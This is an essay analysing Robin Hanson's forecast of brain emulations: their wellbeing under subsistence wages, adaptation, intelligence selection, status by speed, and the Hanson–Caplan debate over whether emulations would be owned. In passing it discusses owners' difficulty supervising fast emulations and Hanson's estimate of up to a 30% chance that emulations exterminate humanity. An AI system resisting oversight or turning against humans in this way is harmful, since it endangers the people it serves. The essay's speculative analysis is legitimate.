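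*For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) asked nearly 20,000 people in seven countries to imagine having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them extra years, but paying for it would leave them and their households in poverty for the rest of their lives. Someone with 10 years left who could gain 10 more was choosing between 10 ordinary years and 20 poor ones. If all years count equally, it makes sense to take the drug only if a poor year is worth more than half an ordinary one. More generally, someone with D years left and N to gain should take it if poverty destroys less than N/(D + N) of a year's value.

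The median respondent put that fraction at 0.87 in the first round of the survey and 0.95 in the second. The averages were lower, at 0.67 and 0.76. Decerf and colleagues suggest 0.75 as a middle value, which makes a year in poverty worth a quarter of an ordinary year. Two thirds of respondents in the second round also thought people in their country would rather live to 50 free from poverty than to 75 in poverty.

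These numbers are alarming if emulated lives would be like poor human ones, but the people choosing were mostly not poor. The healthy participants in the dialysis study were too pessimistic about a condition they had never experienced, and these respondents may have been too. In Nigeria, the poorest country in the survey, the median was only 0.64, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 in the other four countries in the first round, as we would expect if people adapt to poverty. But answers varied little with respondents' own income, and showing people photographs of a poor household in their country made hardly any difference. Some respondents may also have been thinking of their children, who would be poor too.

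Decerf and colleagues assume that a year of poverty is never worse than a year of being dead, so the survey can't show whether poor lives are above the zero point. It is better evidence of who would agree to emulation. If most people would give up years of life to avoid poverty, few would volunteer for a future on subsistence wages, and those few would be unusual.

### A population that remembers being rich

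Hanson compares emulations with the poor people of the past and, in a passage that Econlib quotes from his book, with the billion people who still live near subsistence. Most of those people grew up poor, but a copy of a well-paid lawyer would remember her salary, house and holidays, and would at first judge its own life against them.

Slate Star Codex's *Things Probably Matter* (2016) suggests that happiness may depend on expectations, because people judge their lives against whatever seems normal to them. On this hypothesis, Germans in the ruins of Berlin in 1948 reported less happiness because they remembered life before the war, while Americans after 1950 reported no more happiness than before because everyone around them was getting richer too. Scott Alexander admits that the idea sounds ad hoc, and that it implies people in China who grew up poor should have been delighted by the economic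 boom. The Berlin example is also weak evidence about memory, since people in a ruined city have plenty of other reasons to be unhappy.

How long a copy would feel the loss depends on how quickly its reference point fell. Suppose a lawyer was used to $60,000 a year, her copies earn $15,000, and the gap between what they are used to and what they get shrinks by 20% each subjective year, though nobody knows the real rate.

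| When the copy starts | Gap at the start of its life |
|---|---|
| Straight after the scan | $45,000 |
| From a copy with 5 years at the low wage | about $14,700 |
| From a copy with 10 years at the low wage | about $4,800 |
| From a copy with 20 years at the low wage | about $500 |

A short-lived copy, such as one that ran for an hour, would have no time to adapt and would keep the reference point it started with. But an operator could save a mind that had already adapted and start every later copy from it. Millions of copies could then avoid the years of disappointment that one person went through. Humans can't do this, because their children have to learn from scratch what to expect. Hanson expects most workers to be copies of experienced emulations, so the typical copy would probably begin with a low reference point.

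In farming societies, the people who remembered an easier life died, and their descendants had never known one. In a population of copied adults, however, everyone descended from the lawyer would inherit her memories of having been rich, though these might fade over the subjective decades. Evidence about people who became poor as adults, such as the German surveys, is therefore a better guide to emulations than evidence about people born into communities with little money. A person scanned while old and ill would make a different comparison, and might be delighted with a cheap virtual body that did not ache.

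If lenders stopped copying people who minded being poor, average satisfaction in surveys would also rise, even if no individual had adapted. The earliest copies would then be better evidence than later ones of how poverty affects ordinary people.

### Copies that know what is coming

In Rayo and Becker's model, the reference point reflects everything a person knows. For a new copy, that would include how the job had turned out for older copies of the same person, so a copy that had read their diaries should be less disappointed. It could also learn from them how quickly it would get used to things, which humans find hard to predict. However, the older copies would be a biased sample if employers had ended or retired those that never settled down.

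Rutledge and colleagues point out that low expectations reduce happiness before the outcome arrives. A copy that expected ten dull years would not be surprised by them, but might start dreading them on the first day. Being right may compensate for some of this. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes studies of perception in which people felt better when they predicted correctly, though in gambling tasks it is pleasant surprises that raise happiness.

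Employers could also manipulate expectations. Rutledge and colleagues calculate that if passengers have just heard that there is a 50% chance of a six-hour flight delay, news of a one-hour delay should make the average passenger happier. An operator could similarly tell each new copy to expect terrible conditions, then provide poor ones. The lie would work repeatedly on short-lived copies, since each would hear it for the first time, but a clan whose members could talk to one another would soon discover it.

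### Hardships that might not fade

Operators could probably switch off bodily pain, the clearest case of suffering that people don't get used to. Other unpleasant feelings would be harder to remove because they help people work and get on with others.

Boredom can get worse over time. An emulation that repeated the same task for years might come to accept its wage but find the work less and less bearable. Short-lived copies could avoid this, because each could start rested and end before the task became tedious. Copies that continue from day to day in a narrow job are most at risk of boredom.

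Fear is a response to what might happen, so expecting the worst can cause it. An emulation that fell behind on its hardware payments could lose its home, its job and its existence at once, and it might dread this even if it never happened. Steady work and a guaranteed minimum of running time would probably relieve this fear more than time to adapt would. Whether a copy should also fear the planned end of a short life is a separate question.

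Loneliness, like hunger, pushes people to find what they lack. Someone who stopped minding isolation would stop looking for company, so it would be surprising if people adapted to isolation easily. Copying whole teams together would protect many workers from loneliness, but not specialists who worked outside such teams or emulations that ran much faster than their friends.

These differences suggest that early emulations would be disappointed for a while by their low pay and plain surroundings, and that later copies would hardly notice them. Boredom, insecurity and isolation would lower mood for as long as they lasted. If so, people who wanted to improve emulated lives should focus less on raising wages above subsistence and more on providing varied work, secure hardware and company.

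### Testing an early emulation

An operator could test this by running copies of one person from the same moment under different conditions. Suppose a volunteer agrees, before the scan, to a trial with four copies. The first keeps the volunteer's old income. The second drops at once to a subsistence wage, and the third reaches that wage in small steps over two subjective years. The fourth reads a diary by a copy that has already lived through the sudden drop, then goes through the same drop itself. All four do the same work for the same hours. Several times a day, at random times, each copy reports its mood and how bored, frightened or lonely it feels.

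If poverty hurts only because it is unexpected, the three poor copies should eventually be as happy as the copy with the old income. If low pay also lowers baseline mood, some difference should remain after the disappointment has gone. The rate at which the difference shrank would replace the invented 20% in the table. Researchers could use short gambling games, like those Rutledge and colleagues used, to estimate the constant w<sub>0</sub> separately from the reaction to recent wins and losses. A second trial could hold pay constant and vary how monotonous the work is, how secure the hardware is or how much company the copies have.

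The copies' ratings might be misleading, since after two poor years a copy might call its mood "pleasant" and mean only pleasant for someone in its position. The operator could check for this by measuring activity in the emulated brain. In brain scans by Rutledge and colleagues, the right anterior insula, a region involved in awareness of the body and emotions, was more active when participants reported being happier. If a copy's ratings recovered but this activity stayed low, its standards might have changed more than its feelings. The operator could also offer each poor copy its old income back in exchange for extra work. A copy that felt fine but accepted eagerly would have recovered by a hedonist's standard but would still lack something it wanted.

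Testing one volunteer would not be enough, because people differ in how quickly they adapt, and a naturally cheerful person might do well in conditions that made others wretched. If a thousand people supplied most of the workforce, each would need a trial before anyone made a million copies. The copies in these trials could suffer too, so the operator should restore the old income of any copy whose mood stayed below neutral for months.

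## Would emulations be smarter and more attractive, and would it raise their status?

People judge their lives against other people's as well as against their own past. Hanson expects the typical emulation to be smarter, more accomplished and better looking than the typical human, so an emulation might do very well if it compared itself with biological humans. It might be only average compared with other emulations, because its colleagues would have the same advantages.

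### How far selection could raise intelligence

The average emulation would be smarter than the average human because employers would choose whom to copy. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that most emulations would be copies of the thousand humans best suited to the available jobs. Scanning itself would not make anyone smarter, so a copy of Cora, the contract lawyer, would reason exactly as well as Cora did.

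Choosing 1,000 people from 8 billion means choosing one in every 8 million. If a trait follows a bell curve, the highest of 8 million people is typically about 5.2 standard deviations above the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely people differ. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this would be an IQ of roughly 178.

Employers would care about productivity, however, and intelligence is only part of that. Suppose r is the correlation between IQ and productivity, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a worker's productivity exceeds the average. The worker's expected IQ is then:

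IQ = 100 + 15 × r × z

| Employers copy | Expected IQ if r = 1 | Expected IQ if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| the most productive of every 8 million people | 178 | 139 |
| the most productive of every 8,000 people | 156 | 128 |

The second row applies if only one person in a thousand agrees to a scan. The correlation makes a bigger difference than the number of volunteers. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical emulation would be extraordinarily productive but have an IQ that about one human in 200 already reaches. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson speaks of copying the best few hundred humans instead of a thousand, but choosing only 300 would raise the highest figure in the table by just about three points.

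These numbers are only illustrations. Too few people have extreme IQs to calibrate tests at that level, and a bell curve that fits ordinary people may not fit the most exceptional ones. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and the true figure would differ between jobs. Hanson expects almost all emulations to have minds near the range of human variation.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

An emulation that ran at a thousand times human speed would have 1,000 subjective days to work on a question that a human had to answer by tomorrow. The human might well think it a genius, but Hanson told one audience that fast and slow emulations are "exactly the same minds". Extra time would let a lawyer read every relevant case, but it would do little for someone who would never have thought of the right idea.

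Readers of Overcoming Bias argued about whether running faster would make an emulation smarter. One wrote that a fool who could slow down the rest of the world would still be a fool. Another replied that anyone who could buy more speed could also buy more memory, and would then keep track of more details and notice connections sooner. This is true of notes and databases, which a fast mind could search during a conversation. Adding memory to the mind itself would be much harder, because engineers would have to redesign a brain they did not understand.

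An operator could test how much speed helps by giving copies of one person the same hard problems, allowing some copies a subjective day to solve them and others a month or a year. If scores stopped rising after a month, running faster than that would not improve that person's scores on problems of that kind.

Operators might also adjust minds to make them more intelligent. McCluskey reports that Hanson allows for at most a doubling of IQ. It is unclear what this would mean, because IQ scores rank people and do not measure amounts of intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70. If scores followed a bell curve, probably nobody alive would have an IQ of 200, so doubling even an average person's IQ would be a large gain. Doubling an IQ of 178 would give 356, which has no clear meaning. McCluskey also wonders whether adjusting an emulated bonobo could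 produce a mind beyond human ability, which would require brains to be only slightly easier to improve than Hanson assumes.

Even large improvements might not change how emulations rank against one another. If every clan bought an adjustment that doubled its members' output, lawyers, for example, would still rank in the same order. A clan that kept an adjustment secret could get ahead for a while, but its rivals would have a strong reason to find or steal it.

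### When everyone is beautiful

In virtual reality, a beautiful face costs no more than a plain one, so Hanson predicts that emulations will have "spectacularly good looks". They would look better than humans do in the flesh. But humans who visited the same virtual places could choose beautiful bodies too, so this advantage would disappear when the two groups met there.

Good looks would reveal very little about an emulation. Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, explains that people cannot directly perceive whether someone is smart or will be a loyal friend, so they rely on signals. A signal is useful only if people who have the quality show it more often than people who don't.

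Suppose half the guests at a party are rich, and 80% of the rich guests but only 20% of the others wear expensive clothes. Someone in expensive clothes then has an 80% chance of being rich. If expensive clothes become free and everybody wears them, the chance falls to 50%, the same as for a guest picked at random. Today, good looks are weak evidence of youth, health, or time and money spent on appearance. In virtual reality they would not be evidence of any of these, though people might still enjoy seeing them.

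Hanson expects emulations to show off their abilities and loyalties instead, though less than people do today, because they would be poorer and know one another better. Talking fast would impress nobody, since speed is easy to buy, so he expects them to rely on being clever. But speed would also make wit easier to fake, because an emulation who briefly ran a hundred times faster could spend five subjective minutes on a joke and deliver it after a three-second pause.

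Accomplishments might be more convincing, and clans could produce them cheaply. Hanson predicts that clans will pay for young members to do impressive things that many older copies can later boast about. If a clan spends $1 million helping one member win a famous prize, and a million copies descend from that member, the clan will have spent $1 for each copy that remembers winning. The prize could impress people in other clans, but it would not distinguish the copies from one another. Hanson therefore expects most emulations to care more about what they achieve in their own job and team.

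Emulations would have to suspect that any unusual experience was a simulation meant to test them. Hanson thinks this would make them especially reliable, but it would also make their loyalty harder to judge, because a worker that refuses a bribe may be honest or may just suspect a test.

Attractive companions would also be widely available, because anyone could copy and run open-source lovers. Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's estimate that a minute with an equal partner should be worth at least about half a minute with the best of these lovers.

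The figure of a half probably comes from the cost of hardware. Suppose running one mind costs $1 an hour. An emulation spends $1 for an hour with a partner who pays for their own hardware, but $2 for an hour with an open-source lover, because it has to run both minds. With $100, it can have 100 hours with the partner or 50 with the lover, so the partner is the better choice unless an hour with the lover is worth more than twice as much.

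This calculation leaves out much of what people want from love. Being chosen by someone who could have chosen another partner is evidence that a person is special, and a lover who is available to everyone doesn't provide it. Shared memories also make an old partner hard to replace. Open-source lovers might therefore compete more with casual affairs than with long marriages. If emulations regularly left happy marriages for such lovers, Hanson's comparison would be more realistic than it looks.

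### Classes based on speed

Speed would divide emulations into classes more clearly than looks or wit. Emulations could talk most easily with others running at the same speed, so Hanson expects them to settle at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below. If the lowest were human speed, the next four would be 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 times as fast. A boss one class above a worker could think for eight minutes while the worker thought for one.

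Hanson expects faster emulations to have higher status, partly because many would be bosses. They would also hear the news first, host meetings, occupy the best locations in a city, and win more arguments. He told his audience that it would be hard to deny that fast emulations are worth more, since they can do more. In Extropy, he had suggested that some might seem like "gods" to others. He compares very slow retirees to ghosts, who know little about the present and can hardly affect it.

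Speed could confer status even if it is easy to buy, because an emulation's status would probably depend more on its usual speed, or its clan's, than on how fast it was running at that moment. Similarly, a tourist who spends a weekend in an expensive district does not gain the status of the people who live there.

Higher-class emulations would not necessarily live more comfortably. A subjective year costs about the same at any speed, so a fast and a slow emulation that earn the same per subjective hour can afford equally good virtual homes. The slower one would still have less power, and might mind that.

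How much the slower classes minded would depend partly on how the faster ones used their position. Cheng et al. (2013) distinguish dominance, which relies on force and intimidation, from prestige, which people earn by sharing what they know. They gave groups of strangers a joint task, then had the members rate one another. Both strategies helped people gain influence. A virtual world could prevent physical violence, but a boss who controlled a worker's hardware could still frighten the worker. A fast colleague who solved everyone's problems might earn respect without much resentment.

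One reader of Overcoming Bias argued that both sides can gain from trade even when one is much richer. Another replied that a mind running a thousand times faster than its trading partner would trick the slower one out of its property, buying its land for glass beads and then buying back the beads for plastic ones. Slow emulations could protect themselves by hiring a fast adviser. If a subjective year costs $10,000, running an adviser at a thousand times human speed for an hour of clock time costs about $1,140, and the adviser gets six subjective weeks to study a contract. The client would still have to trust the adviser, so reputations and enforceable duties would matter more than they do between minds of equal speed.

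### Does poverty hurt less when everyone is poor?

Hanson expects emulations' wages to vary much less than their speeds, and nearly all emulations to be poor. If people mind poverty mainly because others have more, emulations would find their poverty much easier to bear.

The economist Erzo Luttmer provided some of the best evidence for this in "Neighbors as Negatives" (2005). He matched survey answers from about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, to average earnings in their local areas. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness by about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income, and the effect was stronger for people who socialised more with their neighbours.

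If the two effects are equal, cutting everyone's income by the same amount would leave average happiness unchanged. But most of the Americans in the survey were far from subsistence, so their answers are weak evidence about the effects of a subsistence wage. Pew Research Center and others also find low satisfaction in poorer countries. Low income is only part of the reason, but the finding suggests that relative income is not all that matters.

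Caplan doubts that people care much about relative income. Econlib's *Relative Compared to Whom* reports his argument that anyone who wanted to be richer than their neighbours could move to a poorer area, yet few do. A reply in *People barely care about relative income* calls this a poor test, because most people who moved would know they had left a higher-status group for a lower one. Poorer areas may also have worse schools or more crime. Caplan's observation is good evidence that people care more about other things, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to their neighbours' incomes.

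It also matters whether people care about the size of the gap or only about their rank. Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore tested this in "Money and Happiness" (2010), using seven years of data from a large survey of British households. They ranked each person's income among those of similar people, such as others of the same age or in the same region. Rank predicted life satisfaction, and once they accounted for it, neither the person's own income nor the group's average improved the prediction.

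Suppose three colleagues earn $14,900, $15,000 and $15,100. The lowest paid has almost nothing to complain about if the size of the gap matters, but if only rank matters, that worker may feel as bad as if the other two were millionaires. In that case, being similarly poor would comfort workers less than Hanson's forecast of similar wages suggests, unless they ignored tiny differences or didn't know about them. They probably would know about them, since Hanson expects emulations to be more "recorded, measured, priced" than people are now.

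David Card and colleagues found in "Inequality at Work" (2012) that learning one's rank can do harm. They told randomly selected staff at the University of California about a website that listed colleagues' pay. Those who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and work, and more likely to say they would look for new jobs. Those who earned more than the median did not become more satisfied. Because the staff were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence of causation than either of the surveys.

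Comparing ability could be more painful than comparing pay. A person whom employers later copied might have been the best of 8 million at their job before the scan, but would be average afterwards. Able pupils in selective schools go through a milder version of this change. Herbert Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau studied 103,558 fifteen-year-olds in 26 countries in "Big-Fish–Little-Pond Effect on Academic Self-Concept" (2003). In every country, pupils of the same ability thought less of their academic ability when they went to schools with higher average achievement. On average, their opinion of it was a fifth of a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation by which the school's average achievement was higher.

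At that rate, moving to colleagues who are five standard deviations more able would lower a person's opinion of their own ability by one standard deviation. No school is that selective, though, so the true effect could be quite different. Families and schools also choose which pupils go where, so the cause is less certain than in a randomised experiment. And pupils who think less of their ability are not necessarily unhappy. But the results give a reason to doubt that highly able emulations would feel exceptional among equally able peers.

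Pride in belonging to an elite group may make up for some of this. In a study published in 2000, Marsh, Chit-Kwong Kong and Hau followed 7,997 pupils at 44 Hong Kong high schools for four years. Clever classmates lowered pupils' opinion of their own ability, but believing their school had high status raised it. Belonging to a famous clan or team could raise emulations' opinion of themselves in the same way, especially if they cared more about the group's reputation than about their own position within it.

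Shared poverty would also be little comfort to emulations who compared themselves with biological humans, who would own most of the wealth at first. But Luttmer's finding about socialising suggests that emulations would mostly compare themselves with people they often met, and a fast emulation would rarely meet a human. If a human took five seconds to speak a sentence, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would wait 83 subjective minutes to hear all of it.

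### What humans would lose

Humans may be more troubled than emulations by how the two compare. After about sixty talks on his book, Hanson reported that many listeners compared his forecast with one in which other AI takes people's jobs, and that most of them preferred the AI. Some cited concern for emulations' quality of life, but he mostly heard about humans losing status. Humans would have to retire in both futures, and could become rich in both, so jobs and money don't explain the preference.

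Hanson thinks emulations are more threatening than other machines because they would beat humans on the measures humans use to rank one another. People can easily imagine an emulation that is wittier, more successful and better looking than they are, and that laughs at them. Other machines may be too alien for people to compare themselves with.

Games provide some evidence on both sides. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still admire human champions and rarely treat chess programs as rivals for the champions' status. But Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019 and said that AI had become unbeatable, so even an alien machine can evidently take away the satisfaction of being the best. The difference between emulations and other AI may also be smaller than Hanson supposed, because people now talk to AI in ordinary language and can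 compare their own work with what it writes.

Hanson's account of the talks is only his impression of what audiences told him, and people who attend talks about emulation are not typical. Researchers could test his explanation by describing the same future to two random groups, with emulations doing the work in one version and designed AI in the other. If people objected equally to both, or objected to emulations mainly because the emulations themselves would suffer, his explanation would be wrong.

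He predicts that emulations will regard humans with "gratitude, but not respect", much as people today regard their ancestors. Humans would be worse at nearly every job. They would also be slow and retired, and emulations would associate both with low status. But emulations would owe their existence to humans, and the oldest would remember being human.

One weakness of the comparison with ancestors is that biological humans would own much of the hardware that emulations paid to use. Emulations might therefore see them more as absentee landlords than as beloved grandparents. Wealth can bring respect, but it could also bring resentment if the owners seemed to do nothing useful. In Econlib (2016), Caplan expects emulations to form their own identity and come into conflict with humans. He also complains that only about 2% of the book is about the lives of biological humans, which makes the prediction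 of gratitude hard to assess.

Hanson admits that the gratitude could disappear. He told an audience that if large parts of the world tried to stop emulation and failed, the resulting emulations might resent the humans who had opposed them. He therefore thinks humans would benefit from helping emulations come into existence smoothly. But opposing unsafe or cruel emulation need not cause resentment. An emulation might be very grateful to people who spared it a botched early trial by insisting on a delay.

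The first emulations would provide some early evidence on Hanson's prediction that emulations would not respect humans, because many would have living parents, partners and children. If they kept asking those relatives for advice, or chose to run at human speed to be with them, the prediction would seem too pessimistic. If they visited out of duty, and less often every subjective year, it would probably be right, and humans would have reason to worry about how long emulations' gratitude would last.

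## Would emulations be free workers or property?

An emulation that could refuse work could demand rest, company and decent treatment, while one that was owned would get only what its owner chose to give. Hanson expects most emulations to be free, but Caplan expects most to be slaves. They argued about it in a long series of blog posts in 2016 and 2017.

### Pain, docility and what an owner can see

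Caplan began the exchange in June 2016 with his objections about threats of pain and robot-like workers. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had never claimed emulations could not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He argued that threats of pain help only with routine physical labour, and that nobody motivates the world's most productive people with torture.

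Caplan replied in Econlib (2016) that those people are free to quit, unlike Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson had pointed out that slave labour under Stalin and Hitler was unproductive, but Caplan answered that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. He also explained why slave owners in the past often used rewards as well as punishments. An owner who doesn't know what each slave can produce has to guess the quota, and if he threatens to kill everyone outside the top tenth, he must kill nine slaves in ten. Owners of copies could set quotas more accurately, because one copy's performance would show what the others could do.

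Caplan wrote in Econlib (2016) that if he was right, at least 90% of the details in *The Age of Em* were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered his figure to 80%. By Hanson's count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Caplan rejected 12 of 19 claims, six of them only because he pictured emulations as almost literally robots, who never quarrel and have no personality in the human sense.

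After reading about the economics of slavery, Hanson wrote *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, where he describes ownership of a person as three rights: control over the person's pain, actions and income. Plantation owners typically exercised all three over field slaves. Owners of artisans and household servants more often let them decide how to do the work, seldom hurt them, and let them keep some earnings, which a few used to buy their freedom. Debtors are freer still, and can choose their jobs and homes as long as they make their payments. Hanson argues that full control suits simple work, but that most emulations would do complex jobs, for which an investor would do about as well holding an emulation's debt as owning it. He concedes that full control would suit some jobs, and that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill all of them.

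In July, Caplan set out his own argument in five steps:

1. Most humans would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. Humans would at first choose whom to copy and what the copies woke up to, so slavery would be an option.
3. Apart from morality and law, an owner's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is ignorance of what they can do, especially if the owner can select docile ones.
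4. Copying would remove the ignorance. An owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, record the results, and demand as much from all the others under threat of torture.
5. Human control would last, because kindness would cost more as the economy grew, and docile workers would not organise a revolt.

He considers this a fine outcome for humans, and no loss to emulations, since he thinks they would feel nothing.

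Hanson disputes the second step in *Caplan Debate Status*, pointing out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. That is weak protection, because a dying volunteer might accept poor terms and the scanning company might break its agreement.

His answer to the fourth step is much better. In Overcoming Bias' *Oarsman Pay Parable*, he imagines a galley master. If the master can watch each oarsman, he can whip the ones who slack. If he sees only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he knows only the day the ship arrived, the weather may have affected that more than the rowing did, so even terrible punishments will do little to encourage effort. Most skilled work resembles the last case. Tests on a few dozen copies could show how many contracts Cora can review in a day, but not whether she read a particular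 clause carefully this morning or left a loophole in it out of spite.

Unlike galley masters, owners of copies could check work by giving the same contract to two copies who had no contact with each other and comparing the results. Repeating one contract in twenty would add about 5% to costs. The check would be better at catching carelessness than at catching a loophole that every resentful copy of Cora thought of independently, since their results would match.

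Fast emulations would be harder to supervise. Peter McCluskey commented on Caplan's post that an owner who checked in once a day would see a fast worker only once every three or four years of the worker's time. He compared this gap to the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Human owners would therefore need fast emulated overseers and a way to keep them loyal.

Caplan proposes docility as the solution, arguing in Econlib that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners spend nothing on frightening them. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, that owners would prioritize docility over all other qualities only if revolts were frequent and costly, and that such revolts would themselves be a reason to prefer free workers. He also found that docile people tend to be more anxious and less open to new ideas, which usually makes them worse at their jobs.

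But an owner who can choose from 8 billion people gives up little ability by requiring some docility. Suppose docility is unrelated to ability, and employers want the best person in 8 million. If they consider only the most docile tenth, the best of the remaining 800,000 will be about 4.7 standard deviations above average in ability instead of 5.2. The loss will be larger if docile people are less able, as Hanson's reading suggests. Caplan is probably right that selection would favour people who cause little trouble, but those people would still have personalities.

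Caplan's fifth step also weakens Hanson's reason for expecting emulations to leave humans their property, which is that both groups would depend on the same courts and banks. That dependence gives emulations a reason for restraint only if they have property to lose, and Caplan's emulations own nothing. Hanson is far from sure that even his own scenario would be peaceful. After their public debate in October 2016, Caplan reported in Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant 30% at most.

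### What an owner would gain

A reader of Overcoming Bias made a simpler economic case against slavery. If free emulations earn barely more than they cost to run, an owner who pays them nothing saves little, and guarding them could easily cost more than that.

Suppose again that an emulated lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run, and that a free lawyer's wage equals the value of the work. The table shows the owner's yearly gain from each slave, before the cost of guards.

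| Free lawyer's wage | Slaves produce as much | Slaves produce 10% less | Slaves produce 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,500 | $500 | −$550 | $2,600 |
| $12,000 | $2,000 | $800 | $4,400 |
| $15,000 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $8,000 |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $26,000 | $38,000 |

If wages are $10,500, slavery loses money when slaves produce even 5% less than free workers. If wages are $40,000, which is still within the factor of four that Hanson allows, slavery is very profitable even if slaves work badly. The argument that slavery would be unprofitable therefore depends on the prediction that wages will end up very close to running costs.

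It also covers only the wage that the owner keeps. If fear made lawyers produce 20% more, an owner would gain $2,600 per lawyer even at the lowest wage in the table. Low wages therefore weaken the motive to own workers much more than the motive to frighten them.

The same reader suggested that an owner might also frighten a million workers by punishing just one emulation harshly for years, then copying it and pretending that the copies faced the same treatment. Another reader asked why anyone would bother, when an owner could keep whichever copies worked best without being frightened.

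Legal slavery might also push free workers out of the market. Cora won't work for less than $15,000, but an owner can run a slave for $10,000, whatever the slave would have asked for. If slaves were as productive as Cora, their owners would undercut her until she left the trade. If fear and resentment made slaves 10% less productive, an owner would need to spend about $11,100 to supply as much work as one free lawyer, so free lawyers who accepted less than that would stay in business. The workers best able to stay free would therefore be those who asked for almost nothing above their running costs.

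The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landlords gain most from bondage where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, because free workers can then demand high pay. Where workers are plentiful, hunger makes them accept low wages, so landlords don't need to hold them in bondage. Domar's theory supports the prediction that owning emulations would bring little profit, but it also implies that freedom might be worth little to a worker whose only alternative to low wages is to stop running.

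### Skilled work under threat

The history of slavery is less reassuring than Hanson supposed. He wrote that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South, but the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, wrote that the share was at least 25% in Tennessee and as high as 57% in South Carolina. Hansen also noted that the South had well-developed credit markets, so a shortage of credit is a poor explanation for why owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors.

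The history of plantations supports Hanson's distinction between simple and complex work. Stefano Fenoaltea argued in "Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective" (1984) that pain can make people work hard but not carefully, so owners used it for digging and picking and relied on rewards where a careless worker could do expensive damage. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that slave farms in the South produced about 35% more than free farms in the North from the same land, labour and equipment. Other historians dispute the figure, but if it is even roughly right, forced labour in the fields could be efficient as well as cruel.

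Some evidence suggests that force was unnecessary even there. Anderson (2014) describes a South Carolina planter named Brisbane who lost faith in slavery in the 1830s and offered his slaves their freedom. They stayed and ran the plantation for wages, without an overseer. Brisbane was only one planter, and an unusual one, whose neighbours ostracised him for what he did.

Caplan's own example, the Soviet bomb, is closer to the work emulations would do. The scientists feared for their lives, and they tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the crash programme began. But spies had given them the American design, many of the scientists believed their country needed the weapon, and the state rewarded success with cars, country houses and prizes. The Americans had built theirs in about three years, with no design to copy and without threats to their lives. The Soviet case shows that brilliant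 people can do difficult work while afraid, which is surprising on Hanson's account, but not that fear improved the work.

Soviet prison design bureaus support Caplan more strongly because their engineers really were prisoners. The police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, in 1937. In prison he led a team of fellow inmates who designed one of the best Soviet bombers of the Second World War. They ate much better than ordinary camp prisoners and could earn release through good work. This is the milder kind of slavery that Hanson describes for artisans, with threats in the background and rewards from day to day.

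On this evidence, Hanson is probably right that owners would seldom torture skilled emulations, but Caplan could still be right that emulations would have owners. An emulated lawyer with a beautiful virtual office, regular holidays and no way to leave would be in a position much like Tupolev's. Unlike Soviet jailers, owners could also threaten emulations of a thousand different people, see which ones worked better under threat, and copy only those.

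### The bet and the evidence on sympathy

In July 2017 the debate turned to the first step in Caplan's argument, whether humans would sympathise with emulations. Caplan had written that people would treat emulations worse than they treat mammals, and much as they treat video game characters. Hanson found evidence that he thought contradicted this in "Dimensions of Mind Perception", a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. About 2,400 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. They judged which of two characters was more capable of things like pain, joy, planning and self-control. The study covered 18 such capacities.

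One factor, which the researchers called experience, accounted for 88% of the differences between characters, and another, agency, accounted for 8%. Hanson concluded in *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests*, on Overcoming Bias, that people judge minds by a rough overall impression. If a creature appears to feel and think, they assume it has other mental capacities too. Emulations would be at least as articulate and expressive as most humans, so people would rate them highly and want to avoid hurting them.

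Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on a larger survey that included fictional robots who act as though they have feelings, like those in the television series *Westworld*. He would win if participants saw such characters as creatures they should avoid hurting. He also bet that the larger survey would find no big separate factor for being artificial or made of silicon.

Caplan declined, giving three reasons in Econlib. He put little trust in any single academic paper, especially on a strange topic. He thought the study had little bearing on how humans would treat emulations. He also expected people's answers to differ from their behaviour, since most people who advocate vegetarianism still eat meat. He offered instead to bet that no country of more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend its constitutional ban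 on slavery to AIs. Hanson would pay up front, and Caplan would owe him if either prediction failed while both were alive. Caplan would therefore win if nobody built a suitable mind in time, though he was willing to adjust the odds.

A few days later, in Econlib (2017), Caplan pointed out that Kismet had scored almost zero for experience, below the dead woman. He offered to bet up to $500 at even odds that an emulation would score under 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a fetus scores about 0.5, but he and Hanson never agreed on terms. Hanson replied that Kismet was a face that babbled, so participants had probably judged it correctly, and that researchers were unlikely to add emulations to their surveys soon because few people had heard of them.

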